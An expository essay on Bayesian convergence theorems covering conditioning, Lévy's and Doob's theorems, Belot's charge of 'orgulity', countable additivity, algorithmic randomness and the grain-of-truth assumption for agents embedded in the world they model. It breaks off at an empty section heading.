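# What Bayesian convergence theorems guarantee, and why agents inside the world they model may fall outside them

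## Belief revision by conditioning, and what it means to converge

Bayesian convergence theorems are about agents (people, programs or idealised reasoners) that hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. The rule turns the probability of some data under a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the data. If certain conditions hold, such an agent ends up predicting correctly, believing the truth, or agreeing with other agents who see the same data. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use the theorems to defend Bayesian learning, and computer scientists use them to study ideal artificial agents. The most important condition is that the agent's starting beliefs give some probability to the process that produces the data. An agent that watches its world from outside can often meet this condition, but meeting it is hard and sometimes impossible for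 an agent that is part of the world it is trying to learn about.

### Hypotheses, priors and conditioning

The agent receives a stream of observations, each a symbol from a fixed alphabet, such as heads or tails. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite sequence of those symbols. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a hypothesis need not describe any mechanism behind the data. Their fair-coin hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before. Their hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a definite order gives the next card in that order a probability of one and every other card zero, so the forecast changes with each card. The statement "the coin lands heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time" describes a whole family of hypotheses, because it doesn't fix a probability for any particular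 sequence.

Before any data arrive, the agent gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a prior probability $w(\nu)$, and these priors sum to one. When data arrive, the agent conditions on them to get posterior probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning in two steps. The agent first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that the total is one again. The scaling preserves the ratios among the remaining probabilities.

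For someone unsure which of several coins is on the table, a possibility is a pair, made up of a particular coin and a particular endless run of tosses. When the first toss lands heads, every pair whose run begins with tails drops to zero. A coin biased toward tails had most of its probability on those pairs, so it loses the most and its share of the total falls. For data $x$ the result is

$$w(\nu\mid x)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)},\qquad \xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

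The mixture $\xi$ is the agent's overall forecast. Its probability for the next symbol is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current posteriors. The setup needs only a small change for an agent that also acts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a hypothesis about the environment assigns a probability to the next observation given the history and the action the agent has just taken, and the updating works the same way.

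Belief revision in this Bayesian sense is a change in degrees of belief. Logicians use the phrase for a different process, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), in which an agent's beliefs form a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, and the agent adds and removes sentences while keeping the set consistent. Lin (2022), in *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, traces the standard axioms of this logical theory to work by William Harper and Isaac Levi on changes of certainty. In the logical theory, an agent can accept a sentence that contradicts its old beliefs by giving up whatever conflicts with it. This difference matters for convergence because, under conditioning, a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the agent sees.

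### A coin with three possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the agent starts with equal priors on the three values. The agent tosses the coin ten times and sees seven heads. The order of the heads and tails doesn't affect the posteriors.

| Bias toward heads | Prior | Probability of the ten tosses, in their order | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | $0.3^7\times 0.7^3\approx 0.000075$ | 0.02 |
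| 0.5 | 1/3 | $0.5^{10}\approx 0.000977$ | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | $0.7^7\times 0.3^3\approx 0.002224$ | 0.68 |

With equal priors, each posterior is that row's probability divided by the sum of all three. The mixture's forecast for heads on the next toss rises from 0.50 to 0.63, which is not the probability of heads under any of the hypotheses. After ten tosses, the fair coin is still quite plausible. After a hundred tosses with the same proportion of heads, its posterior would fall to about 0.0003.

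### Four things that "converging" can mean

Critics object that Bayesian learning is too subjective because it lets an agent start from almost any prior. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, sets out the usual reply, which appeals to convergence: as evidence accumulates, the differences due to priors disappear and beliefs approach the truth. This reply combines several claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

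The weakest claim is that each of the agent's probabilities approaches some limit, rather than swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The agent has reason to expect this. Before the first toss, the 0.7 coin has weight 1/3. Heads would raise that weight to 0.47 and tails would lower it to 0.20. The mixture gives each outcome probability one half, so the expected new weight is again 1/3. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that posterior weights always have this property under the mixture. They therefore settle down with probability one, as does the fortune of a gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go below zero.

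An agent's beliefs can settle on something false. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the posterior of the 0.7 coin climbs toward one and stays there, so the agent becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Beliefs converge to the truth about a claim when its probability approaches one if the claim is true and zero if it is false. This is a sensible goal only for claims that the observations bear on. The theorem in Nielsen's account covers "the limiting relative frequency of heads is 1/2", which an endless record of tosses would decide, but not whether the coin is a nickel.

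Forecasts can also become correct, meaning that the mixture's probabilities approach those of the true process. How strong a claim this is depends on how far ahead the forecasts reach. The most demanding version looks at every event in the whole future and takes the largest disagreement,

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two forecasts given the data so far. When this distance goes to zero, the forecasts merge.

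An agent's forecasts of the next toss can approach the true probability without its beliefs about the whole future merging with the truth. Suppose an agent spreads its prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's rule, and its forecasts approach the true bias whatever that bias is. Because the prior is continuous, though, the agent gives probability zero to the claim that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.7, and no amount of data changes that. If the bias is 0.7, the claim's true probability is one, so the disagreement about the whole future stays at its maximum. Leike cites a result by Daniil Ryabko that no single forecaster can merge with every coin bias.

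The remaining claim is that two agents come to agree. Suppose a second agent suspects that the coin is biased toward tails and starts with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three biases. Before the tosses, it forecasts heads with probability 0.36, while the agent with equal priors forecasts 0.50. After seven heads in ten tosses, their forecasts are 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. If the coin keeps landing heads 90% of the time, they will end up agreeing almost perfectly on 0.7, and both will be wrong. The theorem on agreement, in Nielsen's account, also requires the two priors to give probability zero to exactly the same events. He and Rush Stewart argue that rational agents need not satisfy this condition, and that when it fails, opinions can polarise on shared evidence.

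### Correct forecasts without the true hypothesis

An agent can make perfect forecasts without having found the true hypothesis. Leike describes a process that produces heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and then behaves exactly like a fair coin. Suppose an agent divides its prior equally between this process and an ordinary fair coin, and the tosses begin heads, heads, tails. This opening has probability 4/27 under Leike's process and 1/8 under the fair coin, so the posterior of Leike's process is 32/59, or about 0.54. Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to all later tosses, so the agent's forecasts are perfect from then on, but its posterior stays at 32/59 whichever hypothesis is true.

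No later toss can change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities, because both now give the same probability to everything that can still happen. The agent forecasts perfectly from the fourth toss on, but it never learns which hypothesis is true.

Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* gives a more dramatic case, in which an inquirer sees only black ravens. In one scenario, all ravens are black. In the other, a demon always keeps a white raven behind the inquirer's back. The inquirer will never see any difference between the two scenarios, but "all ravens are black" is true only in the first.

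Whether this is a defect depends on what the agent wants. Rathmanner and Hutter take the practical view that an agent needs accurate predictions to act well but doesn't need to identify the correct distribution. That seems right as long as everything the agent cares about shows up in its observations. If it cares about a raven it doesn't see, perfect forecasts of the ravens it does see won't help.

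### "Almost surely", and according to whom

A fair coin could land heads forever, but the probability of that sequence is zero, because it is at most $(1/2)^n$ for every $n$. Mathematicians say that an event happens almost surely when its probability is one, even though exceptions like this exist. Nearly all convergence theorems guarantee only that the agent converges almost surely. The agent fails to converge on some streams of data, but the theorems establish that those streams together have probability zero.

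Whether an event has probability zero depends on which probability distribution is used. Leike compares a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 and one that does so with probability 1/3, and considers the event that in the long run heads make up at most half of the tosses. This event has probability zero under the first coin and probability one under the second. Yet both coins give every finite sequence a positive probability, so no finite record could strictly refute either of them. An agent convinced that it holds the first coin therefore assigns probability zero to an event that will almost surely happen if it actually holds the second.

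So the phrase is incomplete without a probability measure, which may be the agent's own mixture, the true process or another agent's beliefs. The philosopher John Earman, whom Nielsen quotes, complained of the "narcissistic character" of theorems that use the agent's own prior to measure the probability of convergence. On that reading, the theorems establish only that a Bayesian agent believes with certainty that it will converge.

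There is a condition under which the agent's certainties carry over to the world. Suppose the true process $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses, with prior weight $w(\mu)>0$. The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms and one of them is $w(\mu)\,\mu(A)$, so for every event $A$

$$\xi(A)\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu(A).$$

If the left side is zero, then $\mu(A)$ must be zero as well. So any event to which the agent assigns probability zero also has probability zero under the process that generates the data.

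### Realizability and the grain of truth

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior probability. In the three-coin example, it holds if the coin's bias is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and it fails for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth", a phrase Meulemans and colleagues take from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 work.

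Leike equates a grain of truth with dominance, meaning that there is a constant $c>0$ such that $\xi(x)\ge c\,\mu(x)$ for every finite sequence $x$. If the prior gives $\mu$ positive weight, this holds with $c=w(\mu)$. Convergence can also hold under a weaker condition, absolute continuity of the true process with respect to the mixture, which requires only that every event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the true process. For convenience, "grain of truth" here covers this weaker condition too.

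The coin that turns fair after its first tails shows that the two conditions differ. An agent that is certain this coin is always fair gives an opening run of $t$ heads only $(3/4)^t$ times its true probability. That ratio tends to zero as $t$ grows, so no positive constant $c$ bounds it from below, and dominance fails. But under the true process a tails almost surely turns up eventually, and from then on the agent's forecasts are exactly right, even though it gave the truth no weight. Few mistaken priors lead to perfect prediction, but this one does because its only error concerns a phase that almost surely ends.

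Realizability is often a harmless simplification when a statistician models a coin, but it is a demanding assumption in games between learning agents. Meulemans and colleagues call it notoriously hard to satisfy when the agents consider many hypotheses about one another.

How hard this is depends a good deal on whether the agent is outside its world or part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. This makes him a Cartesian agent, a term that refers to Descartes's division of mind from matter. Emmy, an embedded agent, lives in the real world. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings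 and is smaller than they are, and her decisions are part of the world she is trying to predict. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is. A short statement of the physics might fit in her head, but a Bayesian hypothesis also has to assign probabilities, and she cannot compute them all.

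## Why a Bayesian expects to reach the truth, and whether that is overconfident

Before seeing any data, a Bayesian agent must be certain that it will reach the truth on every question that an infinite sequence of observations would settle. This holds even if its prior lacks a grain of truth, because the certainty is only the agent's own and doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

### The theorem

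Let the observations be bits, each 0 or 1. An event is a set of infinite sequences of bits, such as all the sequences that contain at least one 1, or all those in which 1s make up half of the bits in the long run. (Some exotic sets have no probability, and the theorem leaves them out.) Write $P$ for the agent's mixture and $P(A\mid x_{1:n})$ for the probability it gives event $A$ after seeing the first $n$ bits of the sequence $x$. Then, with probability one according to $P$,

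$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(A\mid x_{1:n})=\mathbf 1_A(x),$$

where $\mathbf 1_A(x)$ is 1 if $x$ belongs to $A$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Paul Lévy proved this in 1937. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) explains that his theorem also covers numerical quantities. For example, if the bits are the binary digits of the temperature at some place, the agent expects its estimates to approach the true temperature. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, 2022) treats Lévy's result as a special case of a more general theorem by Joseph Doob. It adds that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir found a related theorem in 1982 in a different framework, based on rich formal languages. Their theorem combines convergence to the truth with agreement between agents.

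### Why the theorem holds

Start with how the agent's probability for $A$ moves from one bit to the next. After a record $x$, the next bit is either 1 or 0, and the laws of probability give

$$P(1\mid x)\,P(A\mid x1)+P(0\mid x)\,P(A\mid x0)=P(A\mid x).$$

So the agent's expected next probability for $A$ is its present one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The posterior weights in the three-coin example also had this property.

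A trading example shows why a bounded martingale can't oscillate forever. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if $A$ is true and always trades at the agent's current probability for $A$. Because the price is a martingale, no trading strategy has a positive expected profit by the agent's own probabilities. Now let a trader buy one ticket whenever the price is 0.4 or less, sell it when the price reaches 0.6 or more, and repeat. Each completed round earns at least 0.2. If trading stops after $N$ bits, the trader may still hold a ticket, but it cost at most 0.4, so the trader can lose no more than that on it. With $U_N$ completed rounds, the total profit is therefore at least $0.2\,U_N-0.4$. Since the expected profit can't be positive, the expected number of rounds is at most 2.

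This bound is the same however long the trading goes on, so the probability of infinitely many rounds is zero. The argument works for any two prices $a<b$, with $a/(b-a)$ as the bound. If the agent's probabilities failed to converge, they would cross some pair of rational prices infinitely often. There are only countably many such pairs, and the probability of crossing any given pair infinitely often is zero, so the probability that the agent fails to converge is also zero.

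It remains to show that the limit is the truth value of $A$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an event $B$ that the first $m$ bits determine, for some $m$, and whose truth value differs from that of $A$ with probability less than $\varepsilon$. If $A$ is "a 1 appears at some point", for example, $B$ can be "a 1 appears among the first $m$ bits" for a large enough $m$. Once the agent has seen $m$ bits, it knows whether $B$ is true. Its probability for $A$ then differs from the truth value of $B$ by at most its current probability that $A$ and $B$ differ, which is on average less than $\varepsilon$. Since the truth values of $A$ and $B$ also differ with probability less than $\varepsilon$, the expected gap between the agent's probability for $A$ and the truth value of $A$ is below $2\varepsilon$ from the $m$th bit onward. Because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the expected gap shrinks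 to zero. The agent's probabilities have a limit, so this limit must be the truth value of $A$, with probability one.

Zaffora Blando thinks the theorem matters because it rules out one kind of scepticism. Someone committed to having coherent probabilities can't also doubt that they will learn from experience. She quotes Brian Skyrms's reply to a person who asks why the real world shouldn't lie in the exceptional set: you already believe that it doesn't, "with degree of belief one". This is a good reply to someone who accepts the prior, but it doesn't help anyone who wonders whether the prior is any good.

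### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

Statisticians usually want to learn a parameter, such as the bias of a coin, rather than a fact about the sequence of tosses. Doob proved in 1949 that if infinitely many observations would determine the parameter, the posterior concentrates around its true value, except perhaps when that value lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

This follows from Lévy's theorem. The agent assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a parameter and an infinite sequence. The long-run frequency of heads determines the bias, so the sequence shows whether the bias lies between 0.6 and 0.7, or in any other interval with rational endpoints. There are countably many such intervals, so with probability one over the pairs, the agent reaches the truth about all of them. Therefore, for almost every parameter, as measured by the prior, the agent succeeds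 with probability one under the process with that parameter.

Doob's guarantee does hold under the true process's own probabilities, but only outside the exceptional set, which can be enormous. The agent who considered only the biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives every other bias probability zero, and fails to learn the truth if the coin has one of those. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it (reviewed in Belot 2013, *Bayesian Orgulity*). This is why the agent who uses Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin.

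When each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, it is no longer enough for a prior to give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true parameter. Freedman showed that, for any true parameter and any false one, some prior meets this condition and still almost surely leads the agent toward certainty in the false one. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) note that, in statistics more generally, agents can often learn every parameter when there are finitely many dimensions, but that learning is much more complicated without that restriction. In Freedman's problem, some priors still lead the agent to the true parameter, whichever it is, but the agent has to choose one with care.

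### Belot's charge

Most critics of these theorems had complained, as Earman did, that they prove too little. Belot thinks the situation is worse than that. He regards the certainty itself as a defect, which he calls "orgulity", an old word for pride. His argument has four premises:

1. Whatever its prior, a Bayesian agent gives probability one to reaching the truth on any question that the infinite sequence settles.
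2. On some of these questions, an agent that keeps an open mind reaches the truth only on a topologically rare set of sequences.
3. It is reasonable to keep an open mind on such a question.
4. Someone who knows that a method fails this widely should be free to think that it might fail.

If all four are true, Bayesianism forbids a reasonable kind of modesty.

A "topologically rare" set is small in a sense that doesn't involve probability. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record has some continuation that rules out every sequence in the set. For example, the set of sequences that never contain a 1 is nowhere dense, because adding a 1 to any record rules them all out. A set is topologically rare, or "meagre", if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and topologically typical if its complement is rare.

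Belot also explains the idea with a game in which two players take turns adding a finite string of bits to a growing sequence. The first player wants the infinite result to land in a given set, and the second wants to keep it out. The set is topologically rare exactly when the second player has a winning strategy.

A set can be topologically rare in this sense and still have probability one. An example is the set of sequences in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. The set is still rare, because in the game the second player can add enough 1s on every turn to push the frequency above 0.9, which prevents it from tending to 1/2.

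### Deciding whether a sequence encodes a rational number

Suppose the bits are the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to know whether the number is rational. A number is rational exactly when its digits eventually repeat, as in 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. Let $R$ be the set of sequences that eventually repeat. No finite record settles the question, because any record could continue with zeros forever or in a way that never repeats. For success, Belot requires only that the agent's probability for $R$ eventually stay at 1/2 or above if the sequence is in $R$, and eventually stay below 1/2 if it isn't.

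He calls a prior open-minded about $R$ if, after every finite record, some further data would bring the probability of $R$ to at least 1/2 and other data would bring it below 1/2. Such priors are easy to construct. List the members of $R$, starting with the sequence of all zeros. Give half of the total probability to a fair coin and divide the other half among the members of the list. Nine-tenths of that second half goes to the first member, nine-hundredths to the second, and so on.

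An adversary who knows this prior can keep the agent changing its mind forever. The adversary begins with ten zeros. These have probability 1/1024 under the fair coin but probability 1 under the all-zeros sequence, so the agent's probability for $R$ climbs to about 0.999. From then on, each bit the adversary shows contradicts the most probable remaining member of $R$. Each such bit cuts the joint weight of the members of $R$ to at most a tenth of its previous value and halves the weight of the fair coin, so the odds in favour of $R$ fall at least fivefold. After five of these bits, the probability of $R$ is below 0.25.

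To raise the probability of $R$ again, the adversary goes back to showing zeros. The record so far, followed by zeros forever, is on the list. Its weight stays fixed while the fair coin's weight halves with every bit, so the probability of $R$ eventually passes 0.9. Then the adversary returns to contradicting the agent, and the cycle continues forever. The resulting sequence never repeats, because if it did, it would be on the list and the agent would become certain of it. Yet the agent never settles on the right answer.

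Sequences like this are topologically typical because, in the game, the second player can use every turn to push the agent's probability above 1/2 and then below it, and the first player cannot undo this. So an agent with an open-minded prior fails on a typical set of sequences, and by the theorem the agent gives this whole set probability zero.

Belot proves a weaker result for every prior, open-minded or not: the agent fails on infinitely many sequences, and every finite record is the beginning of one of them. He also grants that other methods do no better on this problem. A non-Bayesian who uses an open-minded method will fail just as widely, but can acknowledge this.

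### Whether topology should guide belief

Several critics reject the step from topology to what an agent ought to believe. In a 2015 passage quoted by Zaffora Blando, Huttegger argued that topology is a theory of closeness and limits and probability is a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason to expect general principles that connect them in the way Belot needs. According to Huttegger, Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues also deny that Belot's topological considerations are relevant to probability, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018).

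The game shows that topology would be a strange guide to how probable a set is. On each turn, the second player can push the frequency of 1s above 0.9 and then below 0.1, so the sequences that have a long-run frequency are topologically rare. An agent who considered topologically rare sets improbable would have to be nearly sure, before tossing a coin, that the frequency of heads will never converge. It would be odd to demand such an extreme opinion in the name of modesty.

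But Belot asks only that the agent be allowed to give failure some probability, and a failure set might deserve a little probability without deserving most of it. He also knows that every prior gives probability zero to some topologically typical set. The failure set troubles him because it has an obvious meaning for the agent, as the set of sequences on which its own inquiry fails. Statisticians also sometimes use topological typicality. Freedman showed in 1965 that, when each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, a typical prior leads to the truth only at a topologically rare set of parameters.

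Another reason to doubt that the agent's certainty amounts to arrogance is that the sequences that mislead it depend on its prior. If the agent worries that it would fail on a particular sequence, it can move a little probability onto that sequence. If the sequence then occurs, the agent becomes certain of it and no longer fails. Belot notes that this repair works for any countable set of failures, though the repaired prior has infinitely many new ones. So the agent can guard against any particular failure it takes seriously, but it cannot express the general worry that it may fail in some way it hasn't thought of. This limitation seems real, but narrower than the word "pride" suggests.

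### Which questions cause the trouble

An agent could also avoid the widespread failure by not being open-minded in Belot's sense. Someone who is certain that the bits come from a fair coin gives $R$ probability zero and never revises it. This agent is wrong only when the sequence encodes a rational number. There are only countably many such sequences, so its failures are topologically rare, and by that standard it does better than an open-minded agent. Zaffora Blando points out that no prior can be open-minded about every event, so an agent that is open-minded about $R$ will be closed-minded about another event.

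Belot finds it implausible that rationality could require a closed mind here. He imagines observing a physical system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic. The data are roughly a second-by-second record of which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is nearer to the planet. A scientist who wants to know whether the record is periodic may reasonably think that no finite stretch of it could permanently settle the question.

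Belot also considers a forecaster who announces a probability of snow each day, when it snows exactly on the days with a forecast below 1/2. The average forecast is then far from the actual frequency of snow, both over the days with low forecasts and over the days with high ones. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to any lasting mismatch of this kind. But Belot shows that, for every prior, the mismatch occurs on a topologically typical set of sequences.

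To determine how widespread the problem is, Zaffora Blando sorts questions by how far a finite record can settle them. Her positive results concern priors with full support, meaning those that give every finite record a positive probability.

| What finite records allow | Example | Where an agent with full support reaches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of bits settles the question | Do the first hundred bits include a 1? | On every sequence |
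| Some record proves the answer if it is yes, but none can prove a no | Does a 1 ever appear? | On a topologically typical set |
| Some method always ends up with the right answer after finitely many changes of mind | Does 1 appear exactly once? | On a topologically typical set |
| Some method settles on yes if yes is right, but no method always settles on the right answer | Does the sequence encode a rational number? | Depends on the prior; only on a topologically rare set if the prior is open-minded |

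The examples in the middle rows still allow failures. An agent who is certain that a coin is fair will keep believing that a 1 must appear, even if every bit is 0. But this failure occurs on only one sequence, so the topological objection does not apply.

Belot's objection therefore doesn't apply to the simplest questions people ask of data, and begins to apply only at the level of complexity of his own example. At that level and every level above it, Zaffora Blando finds questions on which agents succeed only on a topologically rare set. This makes the phenomenon harder to dismiss as a trick with rational numbers, although nobody could answer these questions conclusively from a finite record.

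### Countable additivity

Others accept Belot's demand for modesty and change the theory so that agents can meet it. Zaffora Blando reports that Adam Elga in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) and Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart in a 2019 paper suggest giving up countable additivity. Under this rule, if countably many events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many events.

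The proof of Lévy's theorem uses the stronger rule to conclude that countably many kinds of oscillation, each with probability zero, together have probability zero. It also uses the rule to approximate the event $A$ by an event that a finite record settles. Without the rule, both steps can fail.

An agent might give probability 1/2 to seeing zeros forever and 1/2 to seeing a single 1 at some point, with no idea when the 1 would come, so that each particular position gets probability zero. Countable additivity forbids this, because the probabilities for the positions would have to add up to 1/2, but finite additivity allows it. The agent gave probability zero to a 1 appearing within any finite number of bits, so however many zeros it sees, its probability that a 1 will appear stays at exactly 1/2. If the bits are zeros forever, it never gets any closer to the truth, and it gives probability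 1/2 to failing in this way.

A countably additive agent has to favour some positions over others. Suppose it gives the 1 a probability of 1/4 of coming first, 1/8 of coming second, and so on, for the same total of 1/2. After ten zeros, its probability that a 1 is still to come has fallen to 1/1025, but only because it expected any 1 to come fairly soon.

This reply denies that every coherent agent must be certain of success. It answers Belot if his complaint is only that Bayesians aren't allowed to be modest, since a finitely additive agent may be. But such agents can no longer use the convergence theorem to answer the charge that their starting opinions are arbitrary. Huttegger notes, however, that versions of the theorem still hold for a natural class of finitely additive probabilities. Brian Weatherson has proposed allowing an agent's probabilities to be imprecise, which also removes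 the guarantee.

An agent with limited computing power may not be able to take Elga's way out. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that every computable probability measure on the kinds of spaces at issue here is countably additive. He concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for bounded agents such as people and computers. The agent who expects a 1, but at no particular time, helps show why. It assigns every finite record the same probability as an agent who is certain of zeros forever, yet the two disagree about whether a 1 will ever appear. A program that worked only from the probabilities of finite records couldn't distinguish between them.

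### Infinite questions as idealisations

Nobody ever observes an infinite sequence, and Huttegger has argued in two ways that Belot's problem comes from taking such sequences too literally. His 2015 reply, as he later summarised it, treats two events as the same if no finite number of observations could distinguish them, relative to a suitable background probability. A distinction that appears only at infinity then has no empirical meaning, so the agent cannot be wrong about it.

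In the 2022 paper, Huttegger keeps the distinctions but replaces the infinite sequence with one of length $\nu$, where $\nu$ is a whole number larger than every ordinary one. Abraham Robinson made such numbers rigorous in the 1960s, and Edward Nelson later built a theory of probability on them. Huttegger calls ordinary whole numbers "limited" and the larger ones "unlimited".

In this setting, convergence separates into two properties that are equivalent in ordinary mathematics. The agent can still be sure, up to an infinitesimal probability, that its beliefs will make only a limited number of noticeable swings. But this no longer guarantees that they approach the truth within a limited number of observations, which happens only if the unlimited stages of the sequence add no appreciable information about the question.

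Suppose the agent believes the bits come from a fair coin. Its probability that the very last bit is a 1 stays at 1/2 until that bit arrives, so it is sure that no limited amount of data will bring it near the truth about that bit. But it can expect limited data to tell it roughly how often 1s occur. The agent is therefore sensibly confident of approaching the truth on some questions and not on others.

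Huttegger presents this as a refinement and agrees that the classical theorem is still correct. An agent who asks about an infinite sequence therefore remains certain of success. The reply should satisfy people who think infinite sequences were just a stand-in for very long ones. Others can object that it answers a different question from the one Belot asked.

### Which sequences lead a computable agent to the truth

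The classical theorem shows only that the set of exceptional sequences has probability zero. For agents whose priors a program can calculate, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) says much more about these sequences. It uses algorithmic randomness, a theory of when an individual sequence looks typical of a given probability measure.

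The theory uses tests that give each sequence a score of zero or more, possibly infinite. A high score means that the sequence is peculiar. A program must be able to approximate the score from below, and the average score under the agent's prior must be a finite number that a program can calculate. For a fair coin, one such test counts the zeros before the first 1. Its average score is 1, and only the sequence of all zeros gets an infinite score. A sequence is Schnorr random (after Claus-Peter Schnorr) if it gets a finite score on every such test. There are countably many tests, and each gives an infinite score with probability zero, so the agent is certain that its data will be Schnorr random.

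The agent can also estimate the scores as the bits come in. Huttegger and colleagues prove that, setting aside some especially atypical sequences, a sequence is Schnorr random exactly when the agent's estimates converge to the true score for every test. On such a sequence, the agent also reaches the truth about any event that a finite record can verify, as long as a program can calculate the event's prior probability. The agent has more quantities to estimate if the average scores only have to be finite, not calculable by a program. Convergence for all of these quantities then corresponds to a stricter kind of randomness, called density randomness, under a slightly stronger condition on the averages.

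They also ask whether the agent could know how fast it is converging. A computable rate of convergence is a program that takes a margin of error and returns a number of observations after which the estimate stays within that margin. For some Schnorr random sequences, such a program exists for every test in the original class. The proof covers random sequences for which every function computable with the sequence's help eventually stays below some function computable without it. Under a fair coin, these sequences have probability zero, and whether the other random sequences have computable rates is left open. For the larger class of tests, they describe settings in which every density random sequence has some test without a computable rate. The proof uses the halting problem, which no program can solve.

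This is meant to answer Belot's worry that failure has probability zero but is otherwise mysterious. For a computable agent, the sequences that cause failure for at least one test in the class are exactly those that are not random by its own prior. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), by the same authors, uses these results against several sceptical arguments about convergence theorems.

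The adversary's sequence from the rational-number example is consistent with this. The agent's probability for $R$ keeps rising above 0.6 and falling below 0.4, so the trader from the proof, who buys low and sells high, makes unlimited money by trading at the agent's prices. A program could carry out this strategy, and unlimited winnings by a program are a standard sign that a sequence is not random.

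This explains the agent's certainty, but it doesn't remove the clash with topology. Zaffora Blando shows that if a computable prior has full support, the sequences that are random by Per Martin-Löf's definition, which is stricter than Schnorr's, are topologically rare. An agent with such a prior starts out certain that its data are random in this sense, and no finite record can change its mind, so it is right about this only on a topologically rare set. This example doesn't require an open-minded prior.

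How reassuring this result is depends on where the agent's data come from. If the true process has positive weight in the prior, that process gives probability zero to the set of sequences that are not random with respect to the prior. But an adversary who has studied the prior can choose one of those sequences.

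## What follows when the true process has positive prior probability

If the agent's prior assigns weight $w>0$ to the true process $\mu$, the agent has guarantees that hold under $\mu$'s probabilities, and some of them are quantitative.

### Dominance as a limit on regret

Positive weight gives the mixture $\xi$ dominance over the true process, which means that for every finite record $x$

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w\,\mu(x).$$

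Nearly all the results below follow from this inequality. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, interprets it as a limit on regret. If a forecaster's penalty after each observation is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then dominance means that the mixture's total penalty never exceeds the true process's by more than $\ln(1/w)$. This bound holds on every record, not just on average.

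For the agent with equal priors on coins of bias 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the limit is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. After the ten tosses with seven heads, the mixture's penalty is 6.82 and the 0.7 coin's is 6.11, so the regret is 0.71.

### The chance of losing the truth

Bad luck can make a true hypothesis look improbable for a while. Its posterior is $w\,\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, which falls below $c$ times the prior, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, only if $\mu(x)<c\,\xi(x)$. To find the chance that this ever happens, list every record at which it happens for the first time. No record on the list is the beginning of another, so at most one of them can occur, and their probabilities under the mixture add up to at most one. Each has less than $c$ times that probability under $\mu$. Therefore

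$$\mu\big(\text{the posterior of }\mu\text{ ever falls below } c\,w\big)\ \le\ c.$$

If the true hypothesis has prior probability 0.01, the chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.001 is at most 10%, and the chance that it ever falls below 0.00001 is at most 0.1%. Each bound covers the whole infinite future at once. An agent short of memory could therefore discard every hypothesis whose posterior drops below a thousandth of its prior, with at most a 0.1% risk of ever discarding the true one. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

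The true hypothesis also tends to gain probability. Under the agent's own forecast, the expected posterior of each hypothesis equals its current probability, but that forecast differs from the true distribution. If the coin being tossed is the 0.7 coin, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.7, raising that coin's posterior from 0.33 to 0.47, and tails with probability 0.3, lowering it to 0.20. Its expected posterior is therefore 0.39, up from 0.33.

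### When the posterior approaches one

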